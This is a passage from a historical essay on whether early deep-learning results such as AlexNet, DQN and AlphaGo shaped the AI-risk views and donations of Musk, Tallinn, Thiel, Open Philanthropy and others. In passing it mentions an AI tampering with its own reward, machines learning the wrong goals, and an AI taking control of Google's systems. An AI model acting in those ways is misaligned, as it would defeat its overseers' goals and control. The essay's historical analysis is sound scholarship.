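On LessWrong, a reader with a technical background in AI replied that the remaining hurdles were "massive" and would take longer than five or ten years to clear. Others listed ways narrow AI could do serious harm much sooner, such as helping black-market chemists invent new drugs, but Musk had said he did not mean narrow AI. One recalled that Eliezer Yudkowsky had once wrongly guessed that the singularity, a runaway growth in machine intelligence, would arrive between 2008 and 2015.

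The most interesting reply came from a reader who questioned whether progress implied danger. The reader argued that DeepMind's programs were already general, in that they could learn many kinds of task. If they also turned out to be easy to control, people should conclude that general AI is safer than they had thought, not that it is further away. The reader was right that capability and danger are separate questions. But DQN was easy to control partly because it could only move a joystick, so it is weak evidence about more capable machines.

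Two of DeepMind's founders, who had much more exposure to the company than Musk did, disagreed about how soon advanced AI would arrive. Hassabis thought the dangerous technology was still many decades off, while Shane Legg expected advanced AI considerably sooner. One reader suspected that Musk had been talking to Legg.

Musk's forecast holds up better as a claim about speed. Few of the people who laughed at his dates in 2014 would have predicted what AI could do less than eight years after his comment. Metz and colleagues describe a demonstration at Bill Gates's house in August 2022 in which OpenAI's GPT-4 took an advanced biology test and got 59 of the 60 questions right.

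### The $10 million gift

In January 2015 Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute (FLI) for research on keeping AI beneficial. He had just attended the institute's conference on the future of AI and was an adviser to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which welcomed the gift (CSER 2015). The announcement came on 15 January, four days after FLI publicised the open letter that Russell drafted and Musk signed.

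Musk's stated reason was the judgement of AI researchers. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," he said in the announcement reprinted in Siegel (2015), *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*, adding that he agreed with them. In a video for the institute, quoted in Quartz's *Elon Musk is spending $10 million to save us*, he also argued that some possible outcomes were so bad that civilisation might never recover, so it was better to act before anything went wrong. This second argument requires only a small probability of disaster and no particular evidence of progress.

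Most of the money was for technical research, and the rest was for related work in fields such as economics, law and ethics. Fortune (2015) reported that the programme, which the Open Philanthropy Project had joined as a funder, had awarded $7 million to 37 research groups by July 2015.

Before AlphaGo, Musk came closest to citing ImageNet when he and thousands of others signed the open letter, which mentions image classification. FLI's background article, *The future of artificial intelligence*, attributes the timing of the concern to deep learning, much as CSER's director did. Musk funded FLI, but there is no record of him giving this explanation himself.

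### From the *Nature* paper to AlphaGo

DeepMind's paper on DQN apparently appeared in *Nature* on 26 February 2015. *Google's Artificial Intelligence Masters Classic Atari Video Games* (Walsh, 2015), published the next day, said it had come out "yesterday". Musk tweeted about AI on 26 February, but he recommended an "excellent and funny" introduction to superintelligence on the blog Wait But Why. Within about a week, Russell was using DQN to explain his worries. If the Atari games had been what alarmed Musk, this would have been the obvious time to mention them.

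A month later he shared a stage at the Boao Forum with Gates and Robin Li, the head of Baidu. Musk compared AI to nuclear physics, where releasing energy is easy but containing it safely is hard, and said that safety deserved far more effort than making AI more capable. In September he told CNN that progress was faster than people realised. He said everyone would notice a walking, talking robot, but nobody would notice a vast intelligence running on servers in a dark vault.

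At Stanford in October 2015, Musk finally gave an example of the acceleration. He suggested judging a technology's progress by whether the predicted dates for it are getting earlier or later. If an engineer predicted in 2010 that self-driving cars would arrive in 2030, but in 2015 predicts 2022, progress has been faster than expected. Musk said his own predicted dates for self-driving cars had moved earlier over the previous decade.

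A changed forecast is better evidence than a general feeling that progress is fast. But Musk may simply have become more optimistic, a real possibility given that he runs a car company. Self-driving cars also used several technologies besides neural networks, so the example doesn't show that deep learning had impressed him.

Musk sounded more alarmed in his private emails. On 22 February 2016 he wrote to colleagues at OpenAI that "Deepmind is causing me extreme mental stress", according to Internal Tech Emails, which publishes documents from lawsuits. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified* quotes more of the message, including his statement that DeepMind was "obviously making major progress". He didn't say in what area, but DeepMind had announced four weeks earlier that AlphaGo had beaten the European Go champion, so he more likely meant Go than Atari.

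The email also shows that Musk's greatest fear about that progress was that DeepMind would win. He thought this would be terrible because of the company's "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Hassabis did hope that a single team of the best researchers would develop powerful AI, which he considered the safest approach, but Musk took this to mean that one company would control the technology.

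### What Musk said later

In the documentary *Do You Trust This Computer?*, released in April 2018, Musk eventually cited DeepMind's success at Atari games as a sign of what its AI could do. AlphaGo had made the company famous by then, so his remark shows that he came to see the Atari result as important, but not that he saw it that way in 2013 or 2014. Russell, who had been citing DQN since 2015, also appears in the film.

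In the film, Musk was preoccupied with who owned the technology. GeekWire's *Elon Musk in "Do You Trust This Computer?"* quotes him as saying that a small software update could let DeepMind's AI take control of Google's whole system. In his most quoted line, he said a superintelligent machine in power would be an "immortal dictator".

In April 2026, Musk testified in his lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose. He told the jury that OpenAI existed "because Larry Page called me a 'specieist'" (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). Page meant someone who favours humans over digital forms of life.

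The date of that quarrel is uncertain. Musk testified that it happened in 2015. Metz and colleagues, who interviewed two of the guests, place it at his 44th birthday party in Napa Valley in July of that year. Isaacson places it at Musk's 2013 birthday party, also in Napa Valley. The insult and the setting are the same, so the accounts probably describe the same evening, though Isaacson says the two men often argued about AI.

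The date matters because if the quarrel took place in 2013, it came before Google bought DeepMind and would help explain why Musk tried to prevent the purchase. If it took place in July 2015, it came after that attempt and nearly all his famous warnings, and could explain only the founding of OpenAI. The evidence for 2015 is somewhat better because it includes witnesses other than the two men involved.

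Whichever date is right, Musk and Page were arguing about values, and a better score on ImageNet or Breakout would not have changed either man's mind. Page thought that if machines became more intelligent than people, or even conscious, this would simply be the next stage of evolution. He asked why consciousness would be worth less if someone could reproduce it in a machine. Musk answered that human consciousness was a precious flicker of light in the universe and that he was "pro-human".

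Musk had reasons to tell the story this way in court, since he was seeking more than $150 billion in damages and his case was stronger if he had founded OpenAI to protect humanity. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, suggested that Musk worried about safety mainly when somebody else was in charge. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* reports that Musk also testified that he had met President Obama in 2015 to warn him about AI, and that Savitt asked whether anyone else had ever said the meeting was about AI risk.

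That warning failed, Musk said, because AI at the time was "not good enough to seem scary smart", as ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026) reports. By his account, then, the achievements of 2015, which included DQN's *Nature* paper and the ImageNet records, were not frightening enough to persuade a president. This is consistent with the Edge comment, since a program can be unimpressive and still be improving quickly.

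Musk remembered Google's dominance much more vividly. He told the court that in 2015 Google had all the money, all the computers and all the talent for AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). He was exaggerating, but Google did employ AlexNet's creators, DeepMind's team and the researchers who wrote the sequence-to-sequence paper. The deep-learning results may have influenced Musk indirectly, because Google had hired many of the people behind them or bought their companies.

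One of those people was AlexNet's co-creator Ilya Sutskever. Musk testified that he recruited Sutskever for OpenAI while Page and his co-founder Sergey Brin repeatedly tried to persuade Sutskever to stay. In testimony quoted by Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*, Musk said Page never spoke to him again after that. Metz and colleagues, however, write that the friends stopped speaking soon after the birthday party, and Musk had earlier called the "specieist" insult "the last straw".

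## What evidence did the early funders cite?

The early funders of work on AI risk rarely cited deep-learning results before AlphaGo's match. Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn began giving money before those results existed. The Open Philanthropy Project, which took up the issue in 2014 and 2015, gave most weight to the opinions of AI researchers and to how little money the problem was attracting. The clearest exception is OpenAI's founding statement of December 2015, which names image recognition, translation and speech, though OpenAI's backers were paying to build AI.

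### Jaan Tallinn looked for a bug

After eBay bought Skype, Tallinn sold his shares and was looking for something to do. In 2007 he came across Eliezer Yudkowsky's online essay "Staring into the Singularity". According to Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*, he wrote a program to collect Yudkowsky's more than 1,000 articles and blog posts and spent most of a year reading them on his iPhone. Around 2009 the two men talked for four hours at a Panera Bread near San Francisco, and Tallinn then wrote a cheque for $5,000 to Yudkowsky's institute, now called MIRI.

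In an interview published by Effective Altruism Global (2018), Tallinn said the argument that persuaded him most was recursive self-improvement, I. J. Good's 1965 idea that a machine could design better machines. He said he looks for bugs in an argument as he would in a computer program, and if he can't find one, he gives the conclusion some probability.

This method doesn't depend on experimental results, which is why Tallinn could reach his view five years before AlexNet. He described a weakness of the method in the same interview. Programmers are often sure their code is right until they run it and it fails. Nobody could test the argument about superintelligence that way, so Tallinn had to rely on reading it carefully.

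Tallinn had met Yudkowsky before DeepMind existed, which rules out the account in Fortune (2020) that his experience as an early investor in DeepMind first prompted his concern. In a talk published by FLI, Tallinn says he approached Demis Hassabis after a conference presentation in early 2011, as part of an effort to make AI companies aware of the safety argument. That conversation eventually led to his investment. His fund joined DeepMind's second and third funding rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company.

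Tallinn could then follow DeepMind's progress more closely than most outsiders, but he has said more about why he invested than about what he saw there. He told Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023) that he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care". The Cognitive Revolution podcast interview *Pausing the AI Revolution?* adds that he wanted a seat at the table in companies that might take too many risks. These are reasons for investing in a company he already thought dangerous, and they don't depend on results such as DeepMind's success at Breakout.

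Tallinn's best-documented argument from before AlphaGo draws on the Manhattan Project. Tallinn (2015), in *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?*, recalls a report, written by the project's scientists six months before the first nuclear test, on whether the explosion could set off a runaway reaction and burn up the atmosphere. He thinks this was probably the first research on whether a new technology could end humanity. The physicists did it before anyone had seen a nuclear explosion, so the precedent supports working on safety without waiting for a demonstration.

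By 2018, two years after AlphaGo, deep learning had affected Tallinn's view of the danger. He had originally feared that a machine might improve itself overnight. Deep learning made that somewhat less certain, because a network's abilities lie in millions of learned weights, which are far harder to redesign than a program written by hand. But it also gave him a second scenario to worry about. He said in 2018 that deep learning might produce machines that plan better than people but can't understand themselves.

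### Peter Thiel liked unfashionable bets

Thiel was already among the institute's largest donors in 2007, and his foundation had given it $1.6 million by 2018, according to Popular Science. His reasons are harder to establish than Tallinn's. The closest thing to an explanation from these years is his remark to Fortune (2014) that he looks for an issue where a donation does some good and also "helps draw awareness to a broader set of issues". He was discussing grants to start-ups, including one that grew leather from animal cells, so the remark shows how he chose causes but not what he thought about AI.

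In 2010 Thiel and his venture capital firm put £1.4 million into DeepMind, according to Metz and colleagues. The *Book review* on LessWrong reports that Sebastian Mallaby's history of the company describes Thiel as comfortable with the investment partly because it was so clearly contrarian. That fits the report that he stopped investing in late 2012 because he found DeepMind too mainstream and too expensive.

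The 2012 bidding war for AlexNet's creators helps explain the word "mainstream", which otherwise seems odd for AI that year. AlexNet's success may therefore have made Thiel less keen to invest in DeepMind, by attracting richer competitors. Even so, we couldn't infer from this whether he had become more or less worried about AI, since an investor can expect a technology to change the world and still think the shares cost too much.

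### GiveWell waited for the experts

GiveWell started a branch in 2011 to look for causes that it couldn't measure with its usual methods of judging charities. The branch became the Open Philanthropy Project, now called Coefficient Giving. Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, had heard about AI risk in 2007 and found it fascinating, but he doubted he was qualified to judge it.

Open Philanthropy later listed its early conversations about AI risk. In 2011 its staff spoke to Yudkowsky's institute and to Tallinn. In 2012 Karnofsky published a long critique of the institute. Between February and April 2014, GiveWell interviewed the senior computer scientists Tom Mitchell, Stuart Russell and Tom Dietterich.

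In his 2012 critique, Karnofsky distinguished tools from agents. A route planner is a tool because it suggests routes and leaves the driver to choose. A car that picks a destination and drives there is an agent. Karnofsky thought people would mostly build advanced AI as a tool and could inspect its suggestions before acting on them. He was struck even more by how few qualified people endorsed the institute's arguments. He assumed experts had strong objections that they weren't bothering to state.

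By June 2014 GiveWell's staff disagreed about how much priority to give AI risk. In *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas* (2014), Alexander Berger ranked it below biosecurity and geoengineering research, and wasn't sure it deserved third place. He was inclined to defer to the majority of AI researchers, who weren't worried about powerful autonomous machines, but he had not seen any of them defend that view in a rigorous public assessment. Karnofsky was more enthusiastic in a note added to the post, where he guessed that researchers were doing little about the risk even though useful work was possible.

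Both men wrote this almost two years after AlexNet and five months after Google bought DeepMind, but neither cited a specific result. They said only that the coming decades might bring substantial progress. They disagreed about what the experts' silence meant, and a lower error rate on ImageNet would not have settled the question.

### A conference changed the ranking

GiveWell paused its investigation when it learned that FLI was organising a conference on the future of AI. Howie Lempel, a GiveWell staff member, and Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford doctoral student who advised GiveWell, attended on its behalf. In its March 2015 update, Open Philanthropy called the conference "a major update" because the open letter that followed showed that many qualified people thought preparatory research was worthwhile. Open Philanthropy also mentioned Elon Musk's $10 million gift.

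In its update, Open Philanthropy made AI risk a priority, below biosecurity and level with geoengineering, geomagnetic storms and work that cut across several risks. It saw Musk's gift as a sign that others took the problem seriously, but thought the gift might also have left fewer good projects for a second funder to support. It did not mention any particular AI system.

### The August 2015 report

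GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) sets out the case in much more detail. GiveWell called it a "shallow overview", though it has 51 notes. The table shows what kind of evidence the staff used for each step of the argument.

| Question | Main evidence |
| --- | --- |
| Has AI been progressing? | The opinion of machine-learning researchers, and the open letter's list of successes |
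| When might machines match people in most jobs? | A survey in which many AI researchers saw a substantial chance within 10 to 40 years |
| Could such machines dominate people? | The way people came to dominate other species |
| Would they be hard to control? | Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and the views of two technical advisers |
| Does the field need money? | Two leading institutes with about $1 million a year each, and 300 applicants asking FLI for nearly $100 million |

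The report has only one sentence on recent results, which says that many researchers see substantial progress in machine learning. An accompanying note quotes the open letter's list of successes, including image classification and translation. The report doesn't mention AlexNet, the ImageNet contest or DQN. The staff said they knew of no single good source on recent progress and had learned about it mainly by talking to researchers. The results may therefore have influenced them more than the report shows, but only through other people's judgement.

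Chess is the only game the report mentions. Chess programs took decades to go from competing with the world's top few tens of thousands of players to beating everyone. The staff cited this as a reason to be uncertain about how quickly AI would go from below human level to above it.

The early funders used one general observation about machine learning, which came from Steinhardt. He argued that existing methods make it easy for a machine to acquire knowledge but hard for it to acquire values. A program that learns a false fact can correct itself when its predictions turn out wrong, but it gets no such signal when it has learned the wrong goal. DQN illustrates this, though Steinhardt didn't use it as an example. It learned to play Breakout from the screen, but DeepMind had to give it the goal of raising the score. By this argument, impressive results are worrying if they improve machines'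 knowledge without making it easier to give them the right goals.

The staff's use of the open letter is the least convincing part of the report, because it seems the letter would have counted in favour of the cause whatever its signatories believed. The staff weren't sure whether the signatories really worried about losing control of advanced AI. They saw real worry as a reason to take the problem seriously, but they also saw signing without thinking about the problem as a reason to err on the side of concern.

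Such reasoning can be sound, but only if some other outcome would have lowered the staff's confidence. Suppose they had started at 50%, and thought there was one chance in four that the experts would publish a strong rebuttal, which would bring them down to 20%. If no rebuttal appeared, they should move up to 60%, because the average of the two outcomes has to equal the starting point:

0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 60% = 50%

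The funders' staff looked for rebuttals by contacting senior computer scientists and reading a debate about Bostrom's book on the website Edge. They found the objections in that debate "largely unconvincing". So their argument is coherent, but it depends heavily on their own ability to tell good objections from bad ones.

The funders acknowledged a strong reason not to give, the main one being that the largest risks were probably at least a couple of decades away, so later researchers who understood the problem better might make any early work redundant. They answered that training people and building a research field takes a long time, and that the danger could arrive sooner than expected. Many researchers in the survey gave a 10% chance of human-level machines within ten years. GiveWell had not checked those judgements and said it was unsure how much weight to give them.

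### What the $1,186,000 paid for

The same month, GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explained why Open Philanthropy had given FLI $1,186,000. FLI had planned to award about $6 million of Musk's money in its first round. Lempel and Dario Amodei, then a researcher at Baidu and now the head of Anthropic, read the first applications and concluded that FLI would have to reject promising ones. In May they told FLI to expect at least $1 million more. After the review panel met in late June, they set the final amount, about a sixth of the round's total, so that it would fund all the proposals the panel thought strongest.

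The extra money also made it easier for FLI to fund one-year projects. FLI had to spend Musk's donation evenly over three years, at $2 million a year, so each one-year project would have left money unspent in the later years. Open Philanthropy's grant had no such restriction.

Several of the 37 winning projects, including Russell's, were about teaching machines what people value, and one was about getting AI systems to explain their decisions. GiveWell noted that deep learning was "somewhat under-represented". It suspected that some strong applicants had withdrawn because FLI advised them to ask for less than $100,000, which was hardly enough to justify the effort of applying. So the first large round of grants for AI safety paid for relatively little work on the method behind AlexNet and DQN.

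GiveWell gave two reasons for the grant: the research itself and the success of the first formal competition of its kind. It worried that talented academics might lose interest in the subject if FLI turned them down. This concern was about building a research community, and it would have applied at almost any rate of technical progress.

In September GiveWell (2015) reported that it had raised the priority of AI risk since March and was considering a full-time hire. Karnofsky later wrote that during 2015 he had "significantly changed" his mind about how soon AI might transform society. New results may well have contributed, but he didn't name any.

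### Karnofsky's list after AlphaGo

Open Philanthropy first published a proper list of results on 16 May 2016, two months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. In *Some Background on Open Philanthropy's Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) cited the ImageNet contest, where the best error rate had fallen below the human rate by 2015, and speech recognition, where the error rate on a standard set of telephone conversations fell from about 24% in 2011 to 8% in 2015. He also listed AlphaGo, Atari games, sequence-to-sequence models and attention.

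Daniel Dewey, a researcher working with Open Philanthropy, had compiled the list. He chose results that the organization's technical advisers thought had impressed or surprised AI researchers, so he left out self-driving cars and IBM's victory on *Jeopardy!* Both were among the landmarks in the article that Russell and three physicists wrote for newspaper readers in 2014. The difference supports the view that the earlier article listed things the public had heard of.

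Karnofsky used the list to address whether researchers would need a separate insight for every kind of intellectual task or whether a few general methods might be enough for most of them. He thought that most past progress had required separate insights, but that deep learning's success at so many tasks was some evidence that a few general methods might be enough. If they were, one to three more breakthroughs of the same size might transform society. He put the probability of such a transformation within 20 years at 10% or more.

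Nearly everything on the list happened before AlphaGo, so Karnofsky could have written most of it in December 2015. But he didn't publish it until May 2016, when deep learning was already widely discussed. He wrote that without the 10% estimate, AI risk would probably still have been one of Open Philanthropy's causes, but a lower priority. This suggests that the deep-learning results affected how much effort the cause received more than whether it received any.

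Karnofsky's companion post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence: The Philanthropic Opportunity*, also mentions DeepMind's Atari program, but uses it to explain how a more capable machine might tamper with its own reward, much as Russell had done a year earlier. The post bases its case for funding on three criteria: the importance of the problem, how few people were working on it, and whether useful work was possible. Karnofsky also reported that in 25 recent conversations with AI researchers he had found fewer strong sceptics than he expected.

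### Why Karnofsky says he changed his mind

Later in 2016 Karnofsky ranked his reasons in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*. The reception of *Superintelligence* in 2014 had changed his mind the most. He had skimmed the book before publication and expected AI researchers to ignore or ridicule it. Instead, Russell agreed that the problem was real, and Karnofsky found none of the critics' arguments compelling. Friends in the field told him that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues. He concluded that the experts had never had an unstated rebuttal and that most of them hadn't thought about the question, which the 2015 conference confirmed.

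This is a later recollection, but unusually good evidence supports it. He was already leaning towards this explanation of the experts' silence in his note of June 2014, and the update of March 2015 describes the conference in the same terms.

Deep learning comes further down, among several "other" factors, and it undermined his objection from 2012. Reinforcement learning produces a program that chooses actions and carries them out, so an effective agent might be easier to build than an effective tool. Deep learning also makes a program's reasoning very hard to inspect, and his hope for tools had depended on people being able to inspect it. He had known about both possibilities but thought them unlikely until he saw the excitement about these methods.

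Deep learning therefore clearly changed Karnofsky's argument, and he specifies which step it changed. But he was writing after AlphaGo, and he names two methods and the excitement around them without saying which experiment mattered. The papers Open Philanthropy published in 2014 and 2015 don't include this reason, so it's hard to say when it began to matter to him.

### Sam Altman and OpenAI

Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, published a blog essay called "Machine intelligence, part 1" in late February 2015, the same week as DQN's *Nature* paper. He wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and he recommended *Superintelligence*. He cited successes in chess, *Jeopardy!* and self-driving cars to argue that people stop regarding a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it, and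 so underestimate progress. In a second essay he argued for government regulation. He did not rely on AlexNet or DQN in either essay.

OpenAI's founding statement, published on 11 December 2015, gives deep learning a much bigger part. Ilya Sutskever wrote it with Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer. They wrote that researchers had once expected chess to lead to human-level intelligence, but had ended up with programs that could only search through chess moves. Deep learning, they said, had surprised people by working more widely than expected, with one approach giving the best results on problems as different as recognising objects in images, translation and speech recognition. Sutskever was partly describing his own work, since he had helped to create AlexNet and Google's sequence-to-sequence model.

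The statement, published three months before AlphaGo's match, is the strongest contemporary citation by any group of funders. Sutskever and Brockman expected AI's limitations to keep shrinking until, in the extreme case, it matched people at nearly every intellectual task. They said such a machine could do enormous good, or enormous damage if people built or used it badly. But they named kinds of problems rather than particular experiments, didn't mention Atari games, and said nobody could predict when human-level AI would arrive.

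The statement explains why its authors thought AI was becoming powerful, but it is weaker evidence of what motivated the funders. According to Metz and colleagues, OpenAI grew out of a dinner in the summer of 2015 at which Musk, Altman and several researchers discussed AI, a few weeks after Musk's quarrel with Larry Page. Alton's *The end is nigh* reports that Altman has since called Yudkowsky "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. Yudkowsky's influence came from arguments he had been making since long before AlexNet.

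### Research on the danger, and a machine of one's own

Several of these people paid both for research on AI risk and for companies that were trying to build advanced AI.

| Funder | Research on the risk | Building AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thiel | $1.6 million to MIRI by 2018 | £1.4 million in DeepMind, with his firm; a backer of OpenAI |
| Tallinn | More than $600,000 to MIRI by 2018 | About 1% of DeepMind |
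| Musk | $10 million to FLI | $5 million in DeepMind; a backer of OpenAI |
| Open Philanthropy | $1,186,000 to FLI | Nothing by the end of 2015 |

OpenAI's backers together pledged $1 billion, a hundred times Musk's gift to FLI, although pledged money is not always spent. They included Thiel, who had found DeepMind too mainstream three years earlier.

Research on AI risk can be worthwhile even if advanced AI is 40 years away or will probably never be built. Building AI for the sake of safety makes sense only if someone else is likely to build it fairly soon and less carefully. A funder who believes this needs evidence that the technology is working, so it isn't surprising that OpenAI's statement gives more space to deep learning than GiveWell's report does. Thiel is an exception, since he funded DeepMind's effort to build AI in 2010, when there was hardly any such evidence.

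Tallinn's hope of displacing careless investors also depends on the company having more offers than it can accept. If the company is short of money, a cautious investor mainly helps it build AI faster. DeepMind was closer to that situation in its early years, when few people wanted to fund general AI and Thiel's withdrawal left it looking for cash. By 2023, after investing in more than 100 start-ups, Tallinn thought his strategy had failed, according to Semafor.

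## What did other researchers conclude from the same results?

Researchers who knew the deep-learning results well drew opposite conclusions from them. Nick Bostrom said little about deep learning in *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book that impressed Musk and several funders, but he cited the Atari games in a talk the following spring. Max Tegmark and David Krueger have said that early results alarmed them, though only in hindsight. Andrew Ng, Yann LeCun and other builders of neural networks thought the machines were too limited, or the danger too distant, to justify the alarm. Several forecasts from both sides about what machines could do have since turned out too cautious. People still disagree about how dangerous more capable machines would be.

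### Deep learning in *Superintelligence*

The opening chapter of *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014), on the history and current state of AI, presents neural networks as one of many methods for learning from examples. Bostrom says he doesn't intend to "sing the praises" of them. He treats every such method as an approximation of an ideal learner that would weigh all possible explanations of the evidence. No computer could run the ideal version, because even a single black-and-white screen of a million pixels has 2^1,000,000 possible states, too many to list. If every method is an approximation, it doesn't matter much to his argument which one is ahead in a given year.

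The book came out almost two years after AlexNet, but the main text of this chapter doesn't mention the ImageNet contest. Bostrom writes that recognising objects had "proved challenging", though there had been a fair amount of progress. He describes speech recognition in terms of an older statistical technique and leaves out the deep networks that Android phones had been using since 2012. His table of game-playing programs covers 12 games, from draughts to Go, but no Atari games. Unlike AlexNet, DeepMind's Atari results may have come too late for the book, because they were announced only about seven months before publication.

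In his entry for Go, Bostrom forecast that programs might beat the world champion in about a decade, since the best ones had reached the level of a very strong amateur by 2012 and were gaining about one rank a year. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol less than two years after the book appeared. Bostrom had extrapolated from programs that relied mainly on searching through possible games, and did not allow for a sudden gain from deep learning.

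Bostrom's argument for the danger doesn't depend on deep learning either. He says the case for taking machine superintelligence seriously "need not rely on curve-fitting exercises", and some of his examples involve fairly simple software, such as the programs behind the stock-market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. A large seller's program was designed to sell more quickly when trading was heavy, on the assumption that heavy trading meant plenty of buyers. Other programs began passing the same contracts back and forth, which looked like heavy trading, so the first program sold even faster. At the worst point, share values had fallen by a trillion dollars. Bostrom says these programs weren't particularly intelligent and posed a different kind of threat from superintelligence. He uses them to show that a program will keep acting on a sensible assumption after it has stopped being true.

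Another example is Eurisko, a program from 1981 that taught itself a naval war game. Khatchadourian (2015) recounts in *The Doomsday Invention*, a New Yorker profile of Bostrom, that it played ten thousand practice matches and settled on a fleet of thousands of small, immobile ships, most of them expendable. It won a national tournament with that fleet. The result was evidence that machines find solutions their designers wouldn't choose, and it came thirty years before DQN dug its tunnel in Breakout.

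Bostrom's book contains no sign that deep learning affected his view of when superintelligence might arrive, though it could have. He reports surveys in which experts' median estimates were a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. He thought the experts had put too little probability on later dates.

By contrast, in his 2015 TED talk, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* (Bostrom, 2015), Bostrom said that the action in AI had moved to machine learning, and that the same system could now learn to translate between any pair of languages or to play any Atari game. The talk went online on 27 April 2015, so it is a contemporary citation of the results, and it is more specific than any of Musk's. But Bostrom overstated what DQN could do, since it scored nothing at Montezuma's Revenge and needed a separate network for each game.

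Bostrom used the Atari games to show that AI was no longer confined to one task. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* draws a similar contrast between programs that learn such games by trial and error and the older champions at chess and *Jeopardy!* But Bostrom also said that machines were nowhere near people's ability to learn and plan across many fields. He quoted a median date of 2040 or 2050, much as in the book, so the new results don't seem to have changed his forecast, though they gave him a better illustration.

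### What Tegmark and Krueger remember

In his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark described watching DeepMind's program learn Breakout. *When Machines Run Amok*, a review of the book (Rose, 2017), dates this to 2014. The program played badly at first but soon found a technique that nobody at DeepMind had thought of. Tegmark saw in this a glimpse of how a machine might develop general intelligence.

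This recollection dates from more than a year after AlphaGo's match. It is unclear from the review whether Tegmark saw the program before or after he co-founded FLI in March 2014, so the recollection doesn't show that Breakout led him to start the institute. In April 2014 he and three co-authors published the *Transcendence* article, which left Atari out of its list of landmarks. He may not have seen the program yet, or he and his co-authors may have thought that newspaper readers hadn't heard of it.

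David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, describes being influenced much more strongly by the results. In a memoir published in 2026, he recalls taking Geoffrey Hinton's online course on neural networks in late 2012, just after AlexNet's win. A professor had told him in 2009 that such networks didn't work. He had assumed that human-level AI was at least a century away, but now it seemed more like a couple of decades. He decided to join a deep-learning group, and in 2013 he began a master's degree at the University of Montreal.

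If Krueger's memory is accurate, AlexNet helped shorten his forecast by about 80 years, but he was writing almost 14 years later. He also says that a network generating rambling text, one character at a time, impressed him even more than AlexNet did. That may be true, but such a detail would stand out more to someone writing after ChatGPT. He had already worried about what AI might do to society before he took the course, so the results changed his forecast and his career but not his basic concern.

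The memoir also includes an email he sent to the laboratory's mailing list soon after the open letter of January 2015. He argues in it that competition between countries and companies would push them to use powerful AI before it was safe. He doesn't mention any deep-learning results. His readers were deep-learning researchers who already knew the results, so the omission isn't very surprising, but it leaves the memoir as the only evidence that the results had alarmed him.

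The email started a discussion of 66 replies, 11 of them from Yoshua Bengio, who ran the laboratory. Before Krueger arrived in Montreal, he wasn't sure whether the experts had good reasons for not worrying, looked forward to machines replacing people, or simply hadn't thought about the question. He found that most of them hadn't thought about it. He remembers Bengio blaming the worry on too much science fiction and pointing out that whales have bigger brains than people but aren't superintelligent. Bengio has since become one of the best-known advocates of work on AI risk.

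### Were the programs too narrow to matter?

Many researchers thought deep learning had succeeded at only one kind of task. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Australia, argued this on the day *Nature* published the DQN paper, in an article the World Economic Forum republished as *Why machines playing computer games is so significant*. He wrote that deep learning seemed good at things people do without much thought, such as recognising a cat, understanding speech or playing an arcade game. He was much less sure it would be good at high-level reasoning, such as proving difficult theorems or scheduling all of an airline's planes. DQN did worst at games that required planning, which supported his view.

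Michael Jordan, a leading machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, warned in 2014 against reading too much into neural networks. The name encourages people to think of brains, although each unit only multiplies, adds and applies a simple function. Bostrom said in his TED talk that learning from raw sights and sounds is basically what an infant does, and Russell compared DQN to a newborn baby. Both comparisons encourage the same mistake. Jordan's warning is a reason to doubt them, but it weakens the argument about risk less, because that argument depends on what a machine can do and not on how closely it resembles a brain.

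Khatchadourian reports that in October 2014 Tomaso Poggio of MIT called describing the content of a picture one of the most intellectually challenging things a machine could do. Poggio expected it to take another cycle of basic research, lasting at least 20 years. A month later, Google announced a network that could caption pictures. When Khatchadourian asked about the captions, Poggio dismissed them as automatic associations between objects and words, made without understanding. He then added that human intelligence might be the same thing, in which case he was wrong, and asked how one could decide.

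Tom Mitchell, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon, thought the distance to matching the brain depended on how intelligence works. If the brain is a collection of a million separate tricks, such as one for smell and another for recognising faces, then researchers are very far from matching it and can learn little about one task from success at another. If intelligence comes from a couple of dozen general mechanisms working together, they may be much closer, and a narrow success might matter for general intelligence. Mitchell took some evidence for the second picture from computer vision, which had become pretty good without a million tricks. He told Khatchadourian in November 2015 that he no longer felt, as he had 25 years earlier, that there were "gaping holes" in the field's knowledge.

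In the same article, Russell gave an example of unexpected progress unrelated to Atari. He said "Locomotion: done" about a video of a four-legged robot regaining its balance after one of its designers tried to kick it over.

### Would progress continue?

Andrew Ng was a deep-learning researcher who had worked on the "cat" experiment at Google and by 2015 was chief scientist at Baidu. Robohub's *The case against killer robots* (2015) reposted his best-known interview about AI risk on 27 February 2015, so he gave it at about the time the DQN paper came out. In the full text, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, Ng says he sees no realistic path from current software to machines that turn evil, and that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms.

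He supported this with an argument about data. Programs that translated between English and Chinese had processed nearly all the parallel texts in the two languages, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet they translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of that text. He concluded that the human learning algorithm must be very different. The comparison is good evidence that people learn more efficiently, as are DQN's 38 days of play per game. But an inefficient learner could still become highly capable, because a company can supply more data and computing power.

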